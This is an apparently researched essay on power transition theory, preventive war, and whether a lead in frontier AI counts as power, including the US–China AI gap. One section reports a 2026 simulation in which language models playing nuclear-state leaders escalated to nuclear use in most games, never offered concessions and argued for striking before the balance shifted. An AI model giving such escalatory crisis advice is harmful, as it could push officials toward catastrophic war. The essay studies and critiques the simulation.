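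Other researchers have measured dissatisfaction by the similarity of two states' alliances or the interest rate at which a government can borrow. Writing in DiCicco and colleagues, Levy notes that each attempt has drawn substantial objections and no consensus has emerged, though he finds a recent effort by Susan Sample more promising. He also wants to separate dissatisfaction with the order from revisionism, an actual attempt to change it.

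Chan argues that China has mostly accepted the existing order. Rhamey replies that China may have left Taiwan alone because an invasion across the strait would be so difficult. China's quiet behaviour could therefore reflect either acceptance of the order or the difficulty of changing it by force.

Chan also asks why the dominant state should be satisfied by definition. He thinks the United States has been a revisionist power, citing its policy of regime change and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Rhamey doubts that American dissatisfaction is more than temporary, but he concedes that a dissatisfied dominant power would significantly challenge the theory. Such dissatisfaction would weaken Organski's main reason for expecting the leader to keep the peace.

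### Do declining states strike first?

Lemke looked for the opposite pattern in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003). Rhamey cites it as showing that the dominant state is less likely to attack first than a challenger that has already overtaken it. If so, this is evidence against Copeland's main claim.

Preventive wars are hard to find in data on how power actually changed, because a successful one stops the shift that provoked it. If A destroys B's navy in year 3, the records for year 13 will show no transition, and a researcher looking for wars near transitions will miss a clear case of preventive war. Researchers therefore need to measure the shift that A's leaders foresaw. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated the shifts that governments could have anticipated. They found that war was more likely when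 the expected shift was larger, as Fearon's and Powell's models imply.

The two results are compatible, since Lemke's concerns who attacks after power has visibly shifted and Bell and Johnson's concerns fear of a shift that may never happen. Neither provides much evidence about contests to be the world's leading power, because there have been so few.

### Twelve shifts between great powers

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, tested several theories against one another on the same cases. He selected pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 whose GDP ratio changed by at least 20 per cent over roughly a decade, and where the declining state's planners regarded the rising one as their main enemy in the region. He didn't select pairs by whether they fought, which avoids a common fault of case studies. But planners tend to see the state they expect to fight as their main enemy,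 so his criteria may still have favoured pairs that went to war, as ten of the twelve did.

His own explanation is the declining state's war plan. Under a plan of attrition, an army attacks the enemy's main force and wears it down. Under a plan of manoeuvre, it goes around or through a weak point and paralyses the enemy from behind, as Germany hoped to do to France in 1914 and did in 1940. Lee gives three reasons why a declining state with a manoeuvre plan is more likely to attack:

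- It expects a quick and cheap victory.
- It will lose the plan as well as its strength, because a growing rival can fill the gap that the plan depends on.
- It can't reveal the plan without ruining it, so the rival underestimates its strength and offers too little in negotiations.

The last of these is Fearon's problem of private information. It adds to the bargaining models the idea that a declining leader may be unable to get a good offer because what makes it dangerous is secret.

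| Declining and rising state | Decliner's plan | Decliner had marked military superiority | Parity or overtaking in output | Who began the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, 1860–70 | manoeuvre | yes | yes | decliner |
| Japan and Russia, 1880–1904 | manoeuvre | no | no | decliner |
| Germany and Russia, 1890–1914 | manoeuvre | yes | yes | decliner |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1925–41 | manoeuvre | yes | no | decliner |
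| Japan and the United States, 1933–41 | manoeuvre | no | no | decliner |
| Britain and the United States, 1860–1914 | attrition | no | yes | no war |
| Russia and Germany, 1870–90 | attrition | yes | yes | no war |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia, 1890–1914 | attrition | no | no | decliner |
| France and Germany, 1880–1914 | attrition | no | no | riser |
| Britain and Germany, 1890–1914 | attrition | no | yes | riser |
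| France and Germany, 1929–39 | attrition | no | no | riser |
| Britain and Germany, 1925–39 | attrition | no | yes | riser |

A theory scored a point only if it correctly predicted both whether war would come and who would start it. Lee's theory scored seven out of twelve and Copeland's scored four. Offence-defence theory, in which war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, scored three, and power transition theory scored two. Lee estimates that tossing coins would have scored about three.

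All five declining states with a manoeuvre plan attacked, as Lee expected. But he also expected peace when the declining state had only an attrition plan, and he acknowledges that this prediction failed in five of seven cases.

The scores are less decisive than they look because the table's ten cases come from only four wars, the same four that Organski and Kugler used, and each world war fills four rows. In all four rows where the rising state attacked, Germany was fighting France or Britain in 1914 or 1939. Lee counts these against Copeland, who would treat the two from 1914 as part of Germany's preventive war against Russia. Without those four rows, Copeland is right in four cases out of eight, Lee in seven, and power transition theory in none.

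Lee is also unfair to power transition theory, because he leaves out satisfaction. He marks the theory wrong on Britain and the United States, where there was parity without war. Organski's followers would say that the United States was satisfied, so they would expect peace. Including satisfaction would raise the theory's score to three, or to four if Germany under Bismarck was satisfied too. Either score is still poor, and war followed in all six pairs that never reached parity.

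A state may look for a clever plan because it has already decided to fight, in which case the decision causes the plan. Lee replies that Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914 with only an attrition plan, which it wouldn't have done if wanting a better plan were enough to produce one. This reply is reasonable but rests on one case. It is safer to conclude that a manoeuvre plan makes an attack more tempting for a government that already fears decline. In 2006 Lee predicted that a declining United States would be more aggressive than a rising China, and that American military strategy would determine whether China could rise peacefully.

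### Twelve wars in sixteen transitions

In the best-known count, *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison of Harvard listed 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens's growth. The four cases that did not end in war were Portugal and Spain, Britain and the United States, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s.

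Twelve of the 16 transitions, or 75 per cent, ended in war. Even if the cases were a random and independent sample, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 48 and 93 per cent. The count also doesn't include a rate of war for pairs of great powers that weren't going through a transition. Many of those pairs fought too, because great powers were at war with one another for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

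Allison's list is disputed. Chan complains that Allison's rules for including a war, and for deciding which side was the ruling power, are unclear. He asks why the Opium War between Britain and China is missing, when China still had the world's largest economy in the early nineteenth century. (Chan also said the list omitted the Crimean War, but Yuan-kang Wang corrected him in DiCicco and colleagues, and Chan admitted the mistake.) Levy notes that Allison mixes regional contests with global ones. Revising the list to address these complaints could raise or lower the share of transitions that ended in war. Adding three peaceful transitions would cut it to 63 per cent, and removing three doubtful wars as well would leave nine wars in 16 cases, or 56 per cent.

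Wang defends Allison on some points, noting that Allison doesn't claim to know whether the rising or the ruling power will attack, discusses emotions and choices as well as power, and thinks war can be avoided. But Wang describes the idea as at best a heuristic device for studying American–Chinese relations. A government can reasonably take a warning from it, but shouldn't use the 75 per cent figure as the probability of war.

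### What the reviewers thought survived

The reviewers in DiCicco and colleagues agreed that Chan had damaged Allison's argument but disagreed about power transition theory. Wang thought Chan's criticism of the theory was the stronger half of the book, and would rather build on Gilpin. But Gilpin's ideas, as Levy remarks, never led to a sustained programme of testing, and they look better than Organski's partly because fewer people have tried to disprove them.

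Tadeusz Kugler and Rhamey replied that Chan had relied on old studies. They argued that researchers have since added political capacity, domestic politics, status and regional hierarchies to the theory, and that it never treated a transition as enough to cause a war. Rhamey reduces the theory's core to the claim that parity makes war more likely, which he says tests have consistently confirmed. He treats when war starts and who starts it as separate empirical questions.

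Much of the supporting evidence comes from studies of many pairs of states, including weak ones. Chan objects that the theory was about the world's two strongest countries, whose rivalry decides who writes the international rules. Two minor neighbours aren't fighting over those rules, and an outside power may interfere in their quarrel. There are too few rivalries of the kind the theory describes to test it well, and larger samples include conflicts of other kinds. Lemke's tests within regional hierarchies are a sensible compromise, but a finding about South America is only indirect evidence about the United States and China.

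Levy would treat an attack by the challenger and a preventive attack by the leader as two different routes to war during a transition. He thinks researchers have given far too little attention to who attacked and when. The best-supported parts of power transition theory are the least useful to a declining leader because they don't identify the likely attacker.

Belief in the theory could also affect whether a transition leads to war. Ayşe Zarakol compares it with the political astrology of sixteenth-century Persia and India, where rulers and subjects accepted that a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn marked out a great sovereign. Rulers who wanted authority had to claim the sign, so the prediction seemed to come true. She thinks a widespread belief that transitions bring war could work the same way. Wang answers that the warning might make leaders more careful. There isn't yet enough evidence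 to tell which effect is stronger, because few governments had heard of power transition theory before the late twentieth century.

### Did nuclear weapons end the pattern?

T. V. Paul argued in September 2026 that past transitions are poor guides because nuclear weapons and low-violence rivalry have changed how great powers compete. If rivals now use sanctions, technology controls, cyberattacks and pressure at sea instead of war, a researcher who counts only wars will miss even an intense rivalry.

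Allison's list gives this some support. Before 1945, 12 of his 14 transitions ended in war, and neither of the two since then has. At the earlier rate, the chance of two peaceful transitions in a row would be about 2 per cent. Lee left the nuclear period out of his sample, but he names two shifts within it, the American decline relative to the Soviet Union between 1946 and 1961 and the Soviet decline between 1970 and 1985. Neither led to war between the two countries.

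This is a tiny sample too, and nuclear weapons aren't the only possible explanation. Germany's recent rise has happened among democratic allies, and the Soviet Union may never have come close to American output. Nuclear states have also fought each other on a small scale, as China and the Soviet Union did in 1969 on their border and India and Pakistan did in 1999. The older evidence is probably a poor guide to how likely an all-out war is, but a better guide to whether a declining state will take risks short of one.

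### Rising and declining powers played by language models

Because there are so few real cases, some researchers have turned to simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had large language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

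In each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. Then each chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed. The simulation covered seven kinds of crisis, some of them between a rising challenger and a declining hegemon.

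At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Full nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice and once because Gemini chose it. No model ever picked any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

In the power transition games, the models playing the hegemon wrote that looking weak would invite challenges around the world. In each of these games, the models also produced arguments for seizing an opportunity and acting before the balance shifted. Payne concludes that the results validate the theory's core predictions.

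Simulations with language models are weak evidence about how states behave. The models learned from text that includes a great deal of writing on deterrence, credibility and hegemonic decline, and Payne suggests that Cold War strategic literature may explain how readily they used tactical nuclear weapons. A model that writes like a student of Organski or Copeland shows that their ideas are common in its training data, but it can't independently confirm those ideas.

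The instructions also supplied part of the answer. According to a passage that Claude wrote while playing the rising power, the scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again". But Copeland disagrees with Organski's followers about whether a rising state has any reason to hurry. Since the challenger had been told that time was against it, an early attack on its part couldn't count as evidence for Organski's theory.

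The games also differ from the record of real governments. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, Kennedy agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis, and most great powers in MacDonald and Parent's data retrenched when they declined. Unlike real leaders, the models were under no pressure from voters or generals and had no risk of dying.

Behaviour also varied with the model and the framing more than a theory of power would predict. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular crises, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the crisis. Still, a deadline resembles the closing window that a declining state fears, and the change in GPT-5.2's play fits Levy's point that urgency removes the alternatives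 to force. A fairer experiment would give the models only growth rates and military balances, without words such as "hegemon", and vary whether delay favoured them.

Even that would mainly show how language models behave. Their behaviour matters in its own right because defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring the use of AI to help make decisions in a crisis. If officials of a declining state asked such a model for advice, they might get a fluent argument for acting before it is too late and no suggestion that they concede anything.

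## Does a lead in frontier AI count as power in these theories?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Suppose state A's companies have the best model and state B's are nine months behind. Scholars don't agree on what to count as power, so it isn't clear that this lead makes A more powerful, though A's officials may feel that it does. According to the University of Surrey's research project *Power analysis and power shifts*, there is wide agreement that power is shifting between states, but much less about how far or how to measure it.

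### What each measure would record

| Measure of power | Changes at once | Changes late | Doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski's school: population, output per person, political capacity | Spending on data centres | Productivity and tax revenue | Who has the best model |
| Correlates of War index: six material indicators | Energy use | Military spending, if the armed forces buy AI | The quality of the model |
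| Gilpin: technique and organisation | Technique | Organisation | (he gives no number to check) |
| Copeland: military, economic and potential power | Potential power | Economic and military power | – |

Organski's school counts technology only through output and revenue, so a better AI model matters only once people produce more with it. Building data centres adds to A's output, apart from any imported chips, but it would do so even if the models turned out to be useless.

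Delay makes a large difference. In the running example, A starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while B starts at 60 and grows by 6 per cent.

| Effect of AI on growth | B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| None | year 13.3 |
| A gains one percentage point from year 0 | year 17.8 |
| A gains one point, but only from year 10 | year 14.4 |
| Both gain one point from year 0 | year 13.4 |
| Only B gains one point, from year 0 | year 10.7 |

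A loses most of the benefit if it waits ten years. If B uses the technology and A doesn't, A's invention lets B overtake A sooner.

The Correlates of War index averages a country's share of the world total across six indicators, one of which is energy use. If data centres raised country A's share of the world's energy use by 1.2 percentage points, its score would rise by 0.2 points. Switching to a model that did the same work on half the electricity would lower its score, although the country would be better off. The index suits a period when power depended on steel and large armies, and it is close to useless for measuring a lead in frontier AI.

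Copeland includes technology in potential power, so a better AI model adds to a state's potential power before it has produced anything. In his theory, leaders act on forecasts. If A's leaders believe that AI will revive their economy, their decline looks shallower or easier to reverse, and they have less reason to risk a war. If B has the better model, A's decline looks deeper. For Gilpin, AI might be the kind of innovation that lets an ageing hegemon pay for its commitments without raising taxes. But he thought that such a state struggles to reform the institutions that stand in the way, and that its techniques spread to its rivals in the meantime.

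### AI as an input to growth

A preprint from August 2026, *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, argues that scholars are wrong to treat AI as a separate capability or a single industry. Power transition theory already traces power to demographic, economic and political capacity, and AI acts on all three. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it proposes a way to study AI without testing AI's effects.

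Organski thought that large countries would overtake smaller ones once they industrialised, but AI could reduce the advantage of a larger population. Suppose A has 100 million workers and B has 300 million. If A's software did the work of another 100 million people and B had none, B's advantage would fall from three to one to three to two. B's advantage would grow again once it had software of its own, unless A could keep running much more of it.

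*The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models how population and AI will affect shares of world output up to 2100. In its transformative AI scenario, capital's share of income grows ten times as fast as it has recently. With population trends as of 2024, the United States then produces 25.3 per cent of the world's output in 2100 and China 16.9 per cent. China's economy would be 67 per cent as large as America's, below the 80 per cent at which Organski's followers expect danger to begin. But the model is calibrated to give the United States a technological edge throughout the century, and a projection over 74 years is of little use to a government planning for the next ten.

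AI could raise or lower a state's political capacity. It might help tax officials find hidden income, but it might also shift income from wages, which governments tax easily, to companies that can move their profits abroad. The technology is also largely in private hands. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government could host the world's best AI companies and still be unable to direct them, which in Organski's terms would mean having a large economy but a modest ability to use it.

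### Does it matter who invents first?

The standard explanation of how technology changes the ranking of great powers is that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries, called leading sectors. Ding (2024) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* and in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, keep improving, are useful in many industries and make other inventions more valuable.

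Ding compares three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, Britain benefited most because it spread mechanisation across many trades. Mechanics' institutes with evening lectures helped to train the people who did this.
- In the second, Germany had the star chemists and the leading chemical industry. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts, applied basic chemical processes widely, and overtook Britain.
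- In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. American businesses adopted computers more widely and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Ding attributes these differences mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. On this account, A's nine-month lead matters little if workers in B's factories, hospitals and offices learn to use the older model first.

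*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book with his reply. Daniel Drezner accepts that writers have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but objects that nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until long afterwards. He adds that if a technology takes decades to raise productivity, power transitions begin decades before anyone sees them, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding replies that researchers can get some early warning by counting how many kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary.

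David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed because it had far fewer people than the United States. He adds that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to catch up. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He prefers a measure by the political scientist Michael Beckley that combines GDP with GDP per person. If the two are multiplied, China in Kang's scenario would have a quarter of American power despite having the same GDP.

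Kang has a point about Japan, though. Ding says that Japan's total GDP peaked at 71 per cent of America's and its GDP per person at about 85 per cent, with about half the population. These figures must be measured at different prices, because half the population at 85 per cent of the output per person gives only 43 per cent of the total. Japan would have needed twice the American output per person to match America's total GDP, however well it used computers.

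The choice between the two measures also changes how much AI adds to measured power. If AI raises A's output by 10 per cent while its population stays the same, Organski's measure rises by 10 per cent, but Beckley's rises by 21 per cent because the gain counts once in total output and again in output per person.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. This would be a serious problem for Ding's theory, because if a good enough model can do the engineers' work of fitting AI into a hospital or a factory, a shortage of engineers matters less and the quality of the model matters more. They also note that the countries best at spreading technology do not always become hegemons. Ding's theory explains which countries become richer and more productive, but such countries may not want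 to rewrite the international order.

### Five races

A government has to make other distinctions besides Ding's between inventing and spreading technology. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) describes competition in AI as five races, borrowing the division from Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. One is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

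| Race | Where success would appear as power |
|---|---|
| Develop AGI first | Copeland's potential power |
| Adopt AI across the national economy | Organski's output, by Ding's route |
| Dominate the global AI ecosystem | The revenue and rules that Gilpin's hegemon gets from its position |
| Apply AI in the armed forces and intelligence | Copeland's military power |
| Avoid a race to the bottom on safety | None, though a disaster could reduce all the others |

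The best model gives a country a lead in only one of these. It helps with the others, but A could have the best model while B has more robots in its factories, more foreign customers and an army that adapts faster.

Jackson argues that a government should care about benefits over time minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to correct errors. Suppose country A adopts advanced AI in year 0, gains 10 a year from it and loses 5 a year to such incidents. Country B adopts it three years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. B's total net gain passes A's after year 8. This example assumes A doesn't use its early gains to pull further ahead.

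### Could a lead be decisive?

Some writers think that a large enough lead in AI would matter far more than any of this suggests, because it would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the state could secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position. They are usually thinking of superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in 2024 that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. An essay in Lawfare concludes that, if he is right, the first state with AGI would soon be the only one with usable nuclear weapons and could demand tribute or annex territory. The version of the essay published by LawAI says that he could be right but that this is uncertain.

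Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang also worry that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A report quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares a state that alone possesses superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The institute also describes an economic route to dominance, in which superintelligence speeds up science and industry so much that it changes the distribution of power.

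*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why declining states may fight. Fearon thinks that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. He therefore thinks that a state with AGI could grow enormously rich and still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed country.

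Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match that the bigger side tends to win. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may prevail even if it is much weaker. This is a problem for Organski as well as for Aschenbrenner, because total output, with or without AI, is then a weaker guide to who will get their way.

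The answer depends on whether the weaker state keeps its second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, told Luisa Rodriguez of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, a state could gain unrivalled power to coerce others. Lalwani said one way to undermine deterrence would be to destroy the whole arsenal at once, which would require locating every submarine and mobile launcher. An attacker might also try to disable the command network with a cyberattack, or build a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

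Fearon finds problems with each of these:

- A strike on the whole arsenal needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, they would all work only 37 per cent of the time. The defender can make matters worse with decoys.
- A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly and use printed tables of random codes. The damage from a successful cyberattack would probably also be temporary.
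- A defender against missiles would also have to stop weapons that change course unpredictably, travel under the sea or arrive by smuggling.

Some of these problems don't shrink as computers improve. If a general chooses his route by tossing a coin in private, no machine can know the result in advance. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon uses, thinks that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. He also expects AI, which he calls a "fog of war machine", to make deception easier.

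Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, notes that testing a cyberattack on a nuclear network could itself start a war, and that some states can retaliate even after losing their command systems. It also argues that a 95 per cent effective first strike would change little. Five per cent of a 600-warhead arsenal is 30 warheads, enough to destroy many cities. The summary adds that the United States showed restraint during its early nuclear monopoly, but the American arsenal was then too small to force a Soviet surrender, which weakens the precedent.

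Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees. He thinks a large AI lead could let a state cripple an enemy's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. He notes that military planners have long considered using nuclear weapons for this purpose, and that a successful attack could end a great-power war within hours.

The two sides disagree mainly about time. Most of Fearon's answers are countermeasures the threatened state could take, such as adding decoys, dispersing its launchers or hardening its communications, and he accepts that delays in taking them would matter. If A's ability to find submarines improved in months while B needed years to respond, B would have to rely on its existing forces. But A would also need huge numbers of sensors, drones and missiles, and the factories to make them take time to build and are hard to hide. A decisive advantage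 over Russia or China therefore looks unlikely, though a small arsenal with poor communications could be more vulnerable.

Fearon's starting point is disputed. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, reviewed four books arguing that mutual vulnerability has done little to calm competition between nuclear powers. He thinks parts of their arguments still imply constraints on war, above all the fear of accidental escalation. If the books are right, an AI lead could sharpen rivalry between nuclear states even though neither could disarm the other.

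A lead also has uses short of conquering a nuclear power. Fearon expects AI to help whoever adopts it first against non-nuclear opponents, and in fights over territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. He cites Azerbaijan's use of drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

### Four tests of a lead

An AI lead counts as power in these theories only to the extent that the leader can convert it into force or output, keep rivals from getting the same capabilities, and make the lead last. Rivals must also be able to see it.

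Converting a lead in AI into military power is slow because ideas still have to be put into practice. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for a drone swarm, which somebody still has to turn into factories, production lines and trained units through thousands of decisions. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that this depends more on government and society than on the model. *Engines of Power* compares the military effects of electricity and the submarine, which appeared in the same period, and suggests that AI could transform armed forces as electricity did. A navy could simply buy submarines, whereas electricity changed communications, lighting, ships and factories, and an army gained little from it without an electrical industry behind it.

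Some parts of a lead are harder to keep from rivals than others. A model is a computer file that a thief can copy, and rivals can also learn from published research, researchers they hire and the model's answers. Advanced chips and the plants that make them are much harder to copy. Secrecy can also conflict with the other races. A can't dominate the global AI market while keeping its best models at home, and every foreign customer who learns to use them spreads the skills that Ding thinks matter most.

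Whether a nine-month lead is long enough depends on how fast each side puts its models to use, and a small difference in that speed can cancel the lead. Suppose A's navy needs five years to turn a new model into a working targeting system. If B's navy gets its model nine months later but needs only four years, it will have its system three months before A.

A lead would be worth much more if the model could do AI research. Suppose A's model made research ten times faster and B reached the same point nine months later. By then A would have made seven and a half years of ordinary progress. But if B's research then sped up as much, B would still be only nine months behind on the calendar. A would have to do something irreversible with its advantage within those nine months, but factories, navies and bureaucracies rarely change much that quickly.

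A lead in AI is harder to see than a lead in battleships, which foreign officers could count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. If B can't see A's lead, B won't lower its demands because of it. A could reveal more, but a demonstration may show B what to copy or how to defend itself.

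B's leaders may also believe A has a lead when it doesn't. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever its real abilities. If B's leaders conclude that A will soon be able to disarm them, they have the same reason to act whether or not they are right. A may be unable to reassure them without opening its laboratories to inspection, which would help B catch up.

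## Is the United States the declining state in AI?

At the end of 2026 the United States still led in frontier AI. It is the declining state in AI only if that lead is shrinking and American leaders expect this to continue. Researchers disagree about whether the lead is shrinking, partly because they measure different things.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into one index, found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had been American. The best Chinese models matched the best American ones seven months later on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

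Those figures end in December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged closed ones by an average of four months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so China may have been catching up. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margins of error are several points wide, and the two lags are for different groups of models.

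The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the gap had narrowed, at least in hacking. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind, based on nine tests in five fields. Developers could not have trained on two of those tests, which may explain part of the difference from AISI's estimate, because public test questions tend to end up in training data.

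The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. This needn't contradict AISI's figure of a few months. That figure is how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's level, and American models may have improved a lot since then.

A steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in scores. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one.

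Percentages are even less useful, because the scales used to score AI models have no natural zero. Business Today (2026) quotes the finding in Stanford University's AI Index that the gap has "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. Epoch's average gap of 8 points in 2026 is also small as a percentage, at about 5 per cent of the top score, but it is as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

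Release dates probably also make China look closer to the United States than it is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the true lag is about two months longer than the lag between releases, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The lag may also have started to grow. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) said it could widen to nine months as the United States restricts chips and companies crack down on copying. China probably gained ground in the first half of 2026 and may have begun to lose it by the end of the year.

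### Computing power and copying

Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The ratio for the two countries as a whole is probably smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ratio of five to one.

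IFP calculates that, on past trends, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the shortfall to distillation (training a model on another model's answers). CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese company has done this, others can distil from its model.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Similarly, a lab that trails by a few months can buy training data more cheaply and use techniques that others have already shown to work. Drafting helps a lab keep up, but it isn't enough to put the lab in the lead.

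A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if they count equally, IFP's figures roughly imply that each adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

| American labs' advantage in computing power | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers 3.25 months | Lead with no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3.25 months | 6.5 months | 9.75 months |
| 16 times | 6.5 months | 9.75 months | 13 months |
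| 32 times | 9.75 months | 13 months | 16.25 months |

On these assumptions, stopping all copying would do as much for the American lead as quadrupling the country's advantage in computing power. But copying is hard to stop. Anthropic has said publicly that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but that it expects them to find ways around these measures. ChinaTalk adds that a model's code and actions remain visible to anyone who uses it for programming. The 6.5-month figure is also uncertain because, as War on the Rocks notes, distillation would be difficult to separate from the other causes of China's progress.

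The US advantage in chips looks more durable. The AI Futures Project estimates that US export controls make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together, these estimates imply that Chinese companies bought roughly a sixth as much new computing power. Brookings describes a similar gap in investment. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese chips are improving, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) argued that major bottlenecks remained.

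Model scores are an incomplete measure of a country's position in AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run. China could therefore build a model nearly as good as America's and still lack the chips to run as many copies of it. Counts of computing power are also incomplete, because they don't measure how well companies use it.

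### Electricity, talent and adoption

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is not the sign of victory in AI that many Americans take it to be. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and the country has less per person than the United States. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run inefficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory they lack. If China learned to make those chips in quantity, its electricity would matter much more.

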